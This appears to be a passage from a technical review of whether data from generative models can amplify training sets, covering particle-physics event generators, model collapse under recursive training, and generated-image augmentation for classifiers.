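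Bahl and colleagues applied the stricter test to realistic collisions, training generators on about 500,000 that produced pairs of top quarks. Across all features, the factor was about 0.1 for two networks with the symmetries of relativity built in and about 0.01 for a standard transformer, so unlimited output was worth only about 50,000 and 5,000 events, respectively. In a sparsely populated range of high masses, the output of the two better networks was worth more than the training set, with a factor of about 2 for one of them. For collisions with four additional jets of particles, the first method gave a factor of about 10 in the same range, but there was too little reference data to confirm it.

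The contrast with the toy studies makes sense. A generator can easily improve on a training set of 100 points, because a sample that small has large chance errors. With half a million events, those errors are small, and the generator's faults become the larger source of error.

### Learning one function instead of a whole distribution

A network has an easier task if it learns only the part of the problem that is hard to compute. The probability of each outcome of a collision is a product of several factors. Most are quick to calculate, but one, which comes from quantum theory, can be very slow. In *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) trained a network to predict this factor, which is a smooth function, from its exact values at up to a million points. They left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

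They tested it on collisions that produce a Z boson, looking at the rare cases where the boson has very high momentum. The table shows results for the largest training set.

| Process | Training events in the rare range | Worth, by share of events | Worth, by the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson and one gluon | 3 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| Z boson and four gluons | 7 | 560,000 | 2,000 |

The corresponding amplification factors run from 290 to 80,000. They are less impressive than they look, because each divides by only the three or seven events in the rare range, while the network learned from all million points. For one gluon, a network trained on 100,000 points, none of them in the range, did about as well, and its factor would be infinite. The equivalent numbers of events are therefore more informative than the ratios.

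Still, the gain is real and comes where simulated events are scarcest, whereas the toy generators of the 2025 study had factors below 1 in their tails. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli explain that a generator of whole events has to learn every factor at once, so the hardest one limits its accuracy. Their network also trains on exact values of the function, without random error, while a generator has to infer probabilities from a random sample of events. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a street scene, so the closest counterpart would be a simulator that computes what is known, such as perspective, and has a network learn only the rest.

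### Does the gain come from the data or from the analysis?

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that generated events cannot help anyone who already makes the best use of the training data. Suppose a program simulates top quarks with a mass of 173 GeV, but the sample is so small that it fits a mass of 175 GeV just as well. A generator trained on that sample can produce any number of events, but they will fit both masses too. Only more events from the original program can show which mass is correct.

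The theorem holds because training a generator is one of the many things an analyst could do with the sample, so the best possible analysis is at least as good as any that uses a generator. It assumes that the generator replaces the whole simulation and that the analyst can choose any method.

The Gaussian example shows how this fits with an amplification factor of 70. Matchev and colleagues drew 100 points from a Gaussian, enough to estimate its mean to within about 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian to the points and generated more from the fit. However many they generated, the error in the mean stayed at about 0.1, an amplification factor of 1. The generated points improve the estimate of the share between 0 and 0.5 only for someone who would otherwise have counted the original points. An analyst who knew that the distribution was Gaussian could have calculated the share from the fitted curve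 just as accurately without generating anything. Generated data let a method that doesn't do any fitting itself benefit from the fit.

Matchev and colleagues accept that a poor analysis can gain from generated data. In their deliberately silly example, an analyst first throws away half of the events at random. A generator trained on the full sample can then double the value of the data, because the analyst can generate more events to make up for those thrown away. They object that in realistic cases nobody knows the size of the gain beforehand, and physicists can't report a smaller uncertainty unless they can calculate it. The two estimates that Bahl and colleagues later developed address this problem, although the one based on several generators can be too optimistic.

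The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Matchev and colleagues exempt networks that learn from exact values of a function, such as the one for Z bosons. Diefenbacher and colleagues agree that fitting a parabola to generated points would be no better than fitting it to the original ten points. They also warn against amplifying real measurements, which may contain features nobody knows about. That warning applies more to photographs of weather than to the output of a well-understood simulation.

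Image classifiers are not optimal analysts, so the theorem does not rule out improving them with generated images. *Sample Amplification* (2019), a theoretical study of how far one can enlarge a dataset without learning its distribution, likewise predicts much larger gains when the algorithm that uses the data is limited.

### Trading resolution for numbers

Watts and Crow (2024) argue in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* that, in general, a model trained on n events can usefully generate at most n^1.5 events. With 100 training events the limit is 1,000, and with 10,000 it is a million.

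The argument concerns how many bins a histogram should have. With more than about √n bins, random noise dominates, and with fewer than about n^(1/3), the bins are too wide to show the shape. So a histogram of 10,000 events should have at most about 100 bins, and one of a million events at least about 100. Someone who generates a million events from 10,000 can keep the same 100 bins and still have an acceptable histogram, but it contains the same information, and the extra events reveal no finer detail than the original ones could.

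This ceiling does not mean that the million generated events are worth a million real ones. Watts and Crow tested their idea by copying each of 2,000 points 45 times and moving every copy to a random place within its bin. The resulting 90,000 points had roughly the right shape, but each bin kept the chance error of the original 2,000, which is √45 (about 6.7) times the error expected from 90,000 independent points. A standard test of fit decisively rejected the enlarged sample.

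The ceiling isn't strict either. For the calorimeter it would be about 31,600 showers, somewhat below the 50,000 that Bieringer and colleagues reported. Diefenbacher and colleagues interpret it as a limit for methods that add no assumptions, so a network with a correct assumption could exceed it.

Watts and Crow also found that amplifying twice gains nothing. They enlarged 500 points to 2,000 and then enlarged the result. The ceiling stayed at 500^1.5, or about 11,000, rather than the 89,000 that 2,000 real points would have allowed.

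### Training on the output of earlier generators

A generator trained on another generator's output inherits its errors and adds new ones. Over many rounds, this can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality or variety. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used a VAE, a mixture of Gaussians and a language model. Errors first accumulated and moved the models away from the real distribution, and rare events later disappeared permanently.

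Chance alone can cause this loss, even if every generator exactly reproduces the proportions in its training set. Suppose blizzards make up 0.2% of real scenes, the first generator trains on 1,000 real photographs, and each later one trains on 1,000 images from the generator before it. There is a 13.5% chance that the first training set has no blizzards. Once a training set has none, no later one will have any, so the chance rises to about 54% by the fifth training set and about 71% by the tenth.

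In that example, new images replace the old ones in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with training each model on the real data and the output of all earlier models. They worked out the result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship and then produces new data with fresh noise. The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

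| Models trained so far | Only the newest data, same amount each time | Only the newest data, growing amount | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When all data are kept, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's. The noise from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so it adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The middle column shows that if the newest model produces ever more data but the older data are discarded, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

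Keeping the real data bounds the error in this model, but the generated data still does not help. Every later generation is worse than the first, which trained on real data alone.

Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed with the theory. For small language models trained on children's stories, error stayed level or fell from round to round when new stories were added to the old ones, and rose when new stories replaced them. The "real" stories in this test were written by larger language models. A diffusion model for the shapes of molecules also held steady over eight rounds when the old data was kept.

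The VAEs trained on faces are more worrying. When generated data replaced the earlier data, they ended up producing practically one face. When all the data was kept, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe this as a much slower form of collapse. It could be serious for a learned simulator, because rare kinds of weather may disappear as the glasses did, even while the output still varies in major respects.

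Later work is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that keeping all generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone, and proposes weighting real and generated data differently. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that adding a small fixed share of real data each round is not enough to stop collapse, and asks how much would be. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the first model's quality and changes in the training set's size, as well as the share of real data.

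The share of real data can't alone determine whether collapse occurs, since in the regression example real data make up only a hundredth of the total after 100 rounds and the error stays bounded. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a result from November 2026 that collapse is avoidable in repeated Gaussian estimation even as real data vanish. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that grows without limit, while other researchers use it for a loss of variety, which can happen while the average error stays small. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also notes that definitions vary.

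*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a loop in which each round of training mixes fresh real samples with generated ones. It finds that the error from stopping the noising process at a finite point is enough on its own to make the output drift steadily away from the real distribution. The analysis assumes that the generated samples are not labelled. A team can avoid this problem in its own data by labelling every generated image and training each new generator only on photographs. But it can't control what a pretrained generator was trained on, and those web images may already include the output of earlier generators.

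## When does adding generated data improve a classifier?

A classifier trained only on real photographs makes some errors because its training sample is small. Generated images enlarge the sample, but they come from the generator's distribution instead of the real one, so the classifier also learns the generator's mistakes. Adding generated images improves accuracy when the larger sample prevents more errors than those mistakes cause.

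### An error bound for mixed training sets

Classical learning theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from P. Generated examples break this assumption because the generator learned from the same real images that the classifier uses. In *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) derived a bound on the generalisation gap that holds despite this dependence. The gap is the difference between a classifier's error on new data and its error on the training set.

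A narrow gap between a classifier's error on its training set and its error on new data doesn't guarantee that the classifier is accurate. In one of the paper's own examples, two classes of points, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, come from two Gaussians, and the classifier is the average of y · x over the training set. The generator estimates the centre and spread of each class and draws new points around those centres. The new points therefore have nearly the same average as the real ones, and adding them hardly changes the classifier. With 10 real points in 100 dimensions, the generated points still narrowed the gap considerably, probably because the error on the training set rose, not because the error on new data fell.

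Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extended the bound to a more useful quantity, the excess error. This is the difference between the classifier's error rate on P and that of the best classifier of the same kind. For n real images and αn generated ones, with probability at least 1 − δ and leaving out constant factors,

excess error ≤ (2α / (1 + α)) · TV(P, G) + √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)) + stability terms + dependence term + training error

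The discrepancy term, (2α / (1 + α)) · TV(P, G), bounds the error that learning from the wrong distribution can add. The fraction α / (1 + α) is the generated share of the training set, and any classifier's error rates on real and generated images differ by at most the total variation distance, TV(P, G). The factor of 2 appears because the proof uses this bound twice, once for the trained classifier and once for the best one.

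The sample-size term, √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α)n)), shrinks as the training set grows, whether the extra images are real or generated. It is the only term that generated images clearly improve.

The stability terms are

β · [√(αn · log(1/δ)) + (log n + α log(αn)) · log(1/δ)] / (1 + α)

where β is the most that replacing one training image can change the classifier's loss on any image. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the only value of β that always holds is 1. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and log(1/δ) = 1, these terms then come to about 59, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to explain trends and not to predict error rates.

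The dependence term is T · log n · log(1/δ) / (1 + α). T measures, in total variation distance, how much replacing one real image can change the distribution of the whole generated dataset. It is zero for a generator that never saw the classifier's training set. For a generator that returns random training photographs, T is about 0.63 when n = 10,000 and α = 1, because that is the probability that a given photograph appears at least once in 10,000 draws. The last term is the classifier's error rate on the mixed training set, which is often close to zero for large networks.

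A simplified example shows how accurate the generator has to be. Suppose there are 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, all constants and log(1/δ) equal one, and only the discrepancy and sample-size terms matter. Adding the generated images lowers the sample-size term from 1/√10,000 = 0.0100 to 1/√20,000 ≈ 0.0071, a drop of about 0.003, but raises the discrepancy term from zero to the total variation distance, TV(P, G). The bound therefore improves only if TV(P, G) is below about 0.003.

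The street generator that shows snow in 0.5% of scenes instead of 2% is otherwise perfect, but its distance of 0.015 worsens the bound. The one that replaces every blizzard with lighter snow still improves the bound, because its distance is only 0.002.

Generating more images barely relaxes the limit on the distance. With 10,000 real images, the limit never exceeds 0.005, however many generated images are added. Having fewer real images relaxes it much more, and with 100 real and 100 generated images, it is 0.029.

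For GANs, Zheng and colleagues used an existing upper bound on the distance, which shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/4). With its constants also set to one, the bound is 0.17 at n = 10,000, about 60 times the limit. It shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so this ratio grows with more data. They concluded that GANs can help substantially when the training set is small and the classifier overfits badly, but not when data are plentiful.

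### Why accuracy can rise when the bound gets worse

An upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself falls. For example, the bound could rise from 12% to 15% while the true error falls from 10% to 9%.

The total variation distance also includes differences that don't affect the classifier. Generated street scenes in which the sky is slightly the wrong shade could be at a distance near 1 from real scenes and still contain realistic stop signs. The discrepancy term is based on the worst case, in which every difference between G and P leads to wrong labels.

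Kua and Song's analysis also limits how much generated images can help, however loose the bound is. No training set can produce a classifier better than the best of its kind, so the gain is at most the excess error of the classifier trained on real images alone, which is at most that classifier's error rate. In their tests, a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, got 99.58% of handwritten digits right without generated images, so it could gain at most 0.42 percentage points.

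### Generators trained only on the classifier's data

Zheng and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10 with two GANs and a diffusion model. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier, a larger network of the same type as ResNet-18, on the 50,000 real images. It classified 82.9% of test images correctly when the training images were unaltered, and 94.7% with random crops and flips, which stood in for a larger training set. The table shows its accuracy after they added generated images.

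| Generator | No crops or flips, 100,000 added | No crops or flips, 1 million added | Crops and flips, 100,000 added | Crops and flips, 1 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | 87.5 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 90.9 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| EDM (diffusion) | 93.3 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Even cDCGAN's poor images helped when the classifier was trained without crops and flips. Once crops and flips were used, neither GAN's images gave a clear gain, and large numbers of them did harm, but adding the diffusion model's images removed more than half of the remaining errors. Longer training may explain part of that improvement. Every classifier trained for 100 passes through its data, so one given a million extra images also took about 21 times as many training steps.

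Kua and Song controlled for this by comparing generated images with an equal number of transformed copies of the real ones, such as rotated, shifted or recoloured versions, so that both classifiers trained for the same number of steps. All classifiers also used crops and flips, except on handwritten digits. The four generators were a VAE, two diffusion models (DDPM and VP-SDE) and flow matching, a related method that learns a velocity for moving noise towards images. Each generator was trained only on the classifier's own training set. The table gives some of the accuracies for DDPM. The classifiers include ResNet-18 and three newer designs, the transformers ViT and Swin-T and the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2.

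| Dataset and classifier | Real images only | Equal number of transformed copies | Equal number of DDPM images | Eight times as many DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 87.7 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 85.4 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
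| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 58.7 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.7 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The three weaker classifiers gained a lot and ResNet-18 gained almost nothing, which is consistent with excess error limiting the possible gain. But the transformed copies produced between half and nine tenths of the gain from an equal number of DDPM images. Kua and Song report that ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains across their experiments at the same number of training steps. Comparing generated images only with no extra images therefore overstates the benefit of using a generator, since simple augmentation could provide much of the same gain.

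On the other four datasets, the changes were smaller or negative. Classifiers had little room to improve on MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothing. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, VP-SDE and flow matching nearly always helped, but by at most about one point. Losses were clearest on DermaMNIST, which has 6,306 training images of skin lesions. Adding eight times as many DDPM images lowered the accuracy of all four classifiers by 1.1 to 5.0 points, while adding the same number of transformed copies raised it by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

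The DermaMNIST result also shows that a large distance from P need not reduce accuracy. One class makes up 67% of the real images, but the added images had equal numbers from all seven classes. This difference alone put every set of added images, including the transformed copies, at a total variation distance of more than 0.5 from P. The copies still improved accuracy, so the change in proportions can't be the main reason DDPM's images reduced it.

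### Estimating the distance from classifiers

Apart from sampling error, TV(P, G) is at least the largest difference observed between a classifier's error rates on real and generated images. Kua and Song measured this difference for each generator with 36 classifiers.

| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
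| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Generators with higher estimates tended to help less on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the VAE produced blurry images and had an estimate of 0.70. When Kua and Song added as many of its images as there were real ones, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%. These results are modest evidence for the theory, because each dataset had only four generators, each trained once, and some of the same test errors are used to calculate both the estimate and the accuracy gain.

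The estimates also show that the simplified bound is a poor guide to actual accuracy. CIFAR-10 had 45,000 real training images, so adding an equal number of generated ones would improve the bound only if the distance were below about 0.0014. VP-SDE's distance was at least 0.03, some twenty times that threshold, yet its images raised ViT's accuracy from 85.4% to 89.1%.

### Scarce data, better generators and adversarial attacks

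When training images are scarce, a classifier has more to gain from generated ones, but the generator also has fewer images to learn from. Kua and Song repeated the CIFAR-100 test with only 9,000 of the 45,000 training images. Adding an equal number of VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%, whereas doing so with the full set had slightly lowered it. For ConvNeXt-V2, the gain fell from 9.5 points with the full set to 2.4 with the smaller one. The lower bound on VP-SDE's distance rose from 0.08 to 0.31, partly because the generator was also trained for fewer steps.

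Loss of variety may be a particular problem when data are scarce. Salmè and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 and a latent diffusion model on four medical and agricultural datasets. StyleGAN2's recall was below 0.001 on the three smaller sets (3,852 to 40,447 images) and 0.35 on the largest (54,309 images). The diffusion model's recall was between 0.09 and 0.16 on all four, so it missed much of the variety even on the smaller sets, where it did better than StyleGAN2.

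A better generator can help even a strong classifier. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, which used crops and flips, adding 100,000 EDM images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 96.2%. In Kua and Song's tests, adding 90,000 DDPM images left a ResNet-18 at 94.6%, slightly below its accuracy without them. Both generators were trained only on CIFAR-10, but EDM was among the best available. Kua and Song's DDPM had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 11.0, compared with about 3.2 for a carefully tuned version. The two studies used different training settings, so generator quality may not explain the whole difference. Still, the DDPM result doesn't mean that ResNet-18 had reached its limit.

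Classifiers that must withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels have more room to improve, because adversarial training usually needs more data than ordinary training. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used generated images to train such classifiers. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023) did the same, and was the source of the EDM images in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Salmè and colleagues cite a comparison by Sehwag and colleagues in which images from diffusion models gave more adversarial robustness than images from GANs. These results don't show that generated images prepare a classifier for new weather, because resisting tiny pixel changes is different from coping with snow or fog.

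### Generators trained on outside data

Most well-known successes used a generator that had already learned from a huge outside collection. Azizi and colleagues trained Google's Imagen further on ImageNet, used it to generate 1.2 million images, and added them to ImageNet's 1.2 million real ones. All twelve classifiers in the main comparison improved. ResNet-50 gained the most, with accuracy rising from 76.4% to 78.2%, while the strongest convolutional network, ResNet-RS-152, rose from 82.8% to 83.1%. These gains are harder to get than those on CIFAR-10 because researchers had spent years tuning classifiers and ordinary augmentation for ImageNet.

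Adding more generated images reversed the gain. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy for images generated at two resolutions.

| Generated images added (millions) | 256 by 256 pixels | 1,024 by 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| 1.2 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| 2.4 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 3.6 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| 4.8 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| 10.8 | 75.0 | 73.7 |

This is roughly what the error bound would lead us to expect. The weight on the total variation distance rises from 1 with equal numbers of real and generated images to 1.8 with nine times as many generated images, while each additional generated image reduces the sample-size term by less. At 64 by 64 pixels, however, accuracy kept rising up to 10.8 million generated images. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small real images contain less information, which leaves more for generated images to add. They also suggest that the decline at higher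 resolutions may come from bias in the generator.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, studied text-to-image models without further training on ImageNet. They trained classifiers only on generated images and measured how the loss on real test photographs fell as the number of images D grew. From 125,000 to 4 million images, it followed a power law:

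loss ∝ D^(−k)

A larger k means that each doubling of the data reduces the loss by a larger fraction. Even after Fan and colleagues tuned the generators, k was clearly smaller for generated images than for real ones. They attribute this mainly to classes that the generators could not render properly. Additional images of such a class just contain the same errors. For classes that the generators rendered especially well, generated images could scale better than real ones.

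Tuning the generator strongly affected how useful its images were for training. Text-to-image models have a guidance setting that controls how strongly they follow the prompt. Higher guidance makes the requested object easier to recognise but reduces the variety of the images. Across 54 combinations of generator, guidance and prompt, classifiers did badly if either recognisability or variety was too low, and the best guidance was lower than the usual default. Azizi and colleagues also got their best training data with very little guidance. Developers who choose the settings that give the most attractive images will probably get worse training data.

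Fan and colleagues found generated images most useful when fewer than about 500,000 real ImageNet photographs were available, when the test images differed greatly from the training images, and when real and generated images were combined to train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In tests on sketches and artistic renditions, generated images could scale better than real ImageNet photographs, probably because the generators had been trained on many sketches and paintings.

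If that explanation is right, a team may not need the generator. Kua and Song cite two studies that compared generated images with real ones retrieved from the generator's pretraining data: *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (Burg and colleagues, 2023) and *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng and colleagues, 2024). On benchmarks of natural images, the retrieved photographs did at least as well as the generated ones. This comparison is a fairer test of generation than one with no extra images, because both methods draw on the same outside data. The result suggests that much of the benefit in studies like that of Azizi and colleagues comes from the pretraining data. Nobody outside Google could run the same comparison for that study, though, because Imagen's data are not public.

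A team that can search the pretraining collection should try the photographs in it before generating new ones. This isn't always possible, because the photographs may be private or under a restrictive licence, and the collection may lack a combination of conditions that a generator could still produce.

### Trauma photographs and welds

Specialised images are a harder test because pretrained generators have probably seen few examples of them. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, worked on a robot system that looks for injured people after a disaster. Their dataset had 362 images of 211 subjects, who were actors with makeup injuries or medical manikins. Each classifier had to detect severe bleeding or an injury to one part of the body. It took about four hours of work to collect 8 to 16 usable images, and people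 recommend generated data for projects where collection is this slow.

Zhang and colleagues brought each class up to 2,000 training images, using either AugMix, which mixes simple image operations, or one of seven generative methods. They scored the classifiers by macro-recall, the percentage of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over the classes, so a classifier cannot score well by always choosing the most common class. The table shows each generative method's difference from AugMix in percentage points, for ResNet-50 classifiers trained end to end. The final column averages the five tasks.

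| Method | Bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, further trained | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 | −4.7 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | +6.7 |
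| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 | +4.2 |

No method beat AugMix on all five tasks, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that generated data brought no consistent improvement. But the last three methods in the table, which produce variations of a real photograph, all beat AugMix on average. Img2Img with DreamBooth beat it on four tasks and lost by only 0.9 points on the fifth. The other four methods, which make new images from text or random numbers, all did worse than AugMix on average. A model of natural variation, G(x, δ), also starts from a real image, so the better results for editing are mildly encouraging for learned simulators of weather.

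These differences are very uncertain, however. Each validation set included about 30% of the subjects, or about 63 people. In a two-class task, if a class has 20 validation images, a single image changes the macro-recall by 2.5 percentage points. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues repeated the generation with different random seeds but always used the same validation images, so their standard errors leave out the variation due to the choice of those images. They also used standard settings for each generator instead of tuning it, and they say that better tuning might change the results.

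To see whether the generated images were too easy, they hand-picked about 50 examples from each of several methods for visual quality and correct labels, and gave them to classifiers trained with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these than on matched real images. Many generated injuries were clean, well lit and in plain view, while real ones were often dirty or seen from an awkward angle. The selection may have favoured easy images, so the experiment probably exaggerates the difference. But Wang, Schmedding and Huber had found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where classifiers trained on real images did well on generated ones, but those trained on generated images did less well on real ones.

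Generated images add little if the classifier already gets them right. Even a million convincing simulated pictures of a snowy road with the sign in full view would hardly help it recognize a sign half covered in snow.

A second test used photographs of robotic welding, starting with 500 real images per class. AugMix scored 80.5%, and the generative methods scored between 75.4% and 77.8%. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class, without augmentation, scored 77.5%. The best generative methods therefore did about as well as quadrupling the real data, and AugMix did better. Zhang and colleagues give no score for the 500 real images alone, so it isn't clear how much any method added.

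### Medical images and outside information

Zhang and colleagues cite other medical studies that found gains. Sagers and colleagues found that images from diffusion models improved the classification of skin diseases and made it more robust across demographic groups. Akrout and colleagues found similar results for skin lesions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medical photographs are often easier to model because clinics take them under standard conditions, while their own images varied in viewpoint, lighting and background.

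Access to outside information may be a more important difference. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, discuss a 2024 study by Ktena and colleagues, who wanted diagnostic classifiers to work equally well across patient groups and at new hospitals. They trained a diffusion model on outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier would be used. They could then generate images with combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristics that were rare in the labelled data. Adding these images made accuracy more consistent between groups and improved performance at new hospitals.

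Kulynych and colleagues argue that the outside images were the key to this success. They write Q for the distribution on which the finished classifier will have to work, which may differ from the distribution behind its training data. Augmentation succeeds if

error on Q with generated data < error on Q without generated data

A generator trained only on the classifier's training set can smooth the boundaries between classes, as in the CIFAR experiments, but it can't add information about Q that the training set lacks. A hospital that has no images of patients with dark skin can't learn what a disease looks like on dark skin by training a generator on its own images. Kulynych and colleagues therefore doubt claims that such a generator can make a dataset more representative. They cite evidence, mostly from tabular data, that it performs about the same as or slightly better than simple methods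 such as repeating rare examples or interpolating between them.

Like Ktena and colleagues' diffusion model, Robey and colleagues' simulators meet this requirement by learning from unlabelled photographs of the new condition. The classifier gets the missing information without anyone labelling those photographs.

Outside information isn't enough if it concerns the wrong setting. A team also can't tell whether augmentation worked without labelled test data from Q. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that adds generated images and gets better results in its own tests. If another hospital with different patients then uses the classifier, the improvement may disappear or reverse. Testing for this is difficult because teams usually turn to generated data when they have too little data from Q.

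Testing takes less data than training, so Kulynych and colleagues consider augmentation viable for a team that has, for example, hundreds of labelled examples from Q but not the thousands it would need for training. But a few hundred examples can reveal only fairly large effects. With 300 photographs and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which is more than ResNet-50's whole gain on ImageNet. Testing both classifiers on the same photographs reduces the noise in the comparison, but a team with 300 labelled photographs of snow could still easily miss a real gain or loss of one or two points.
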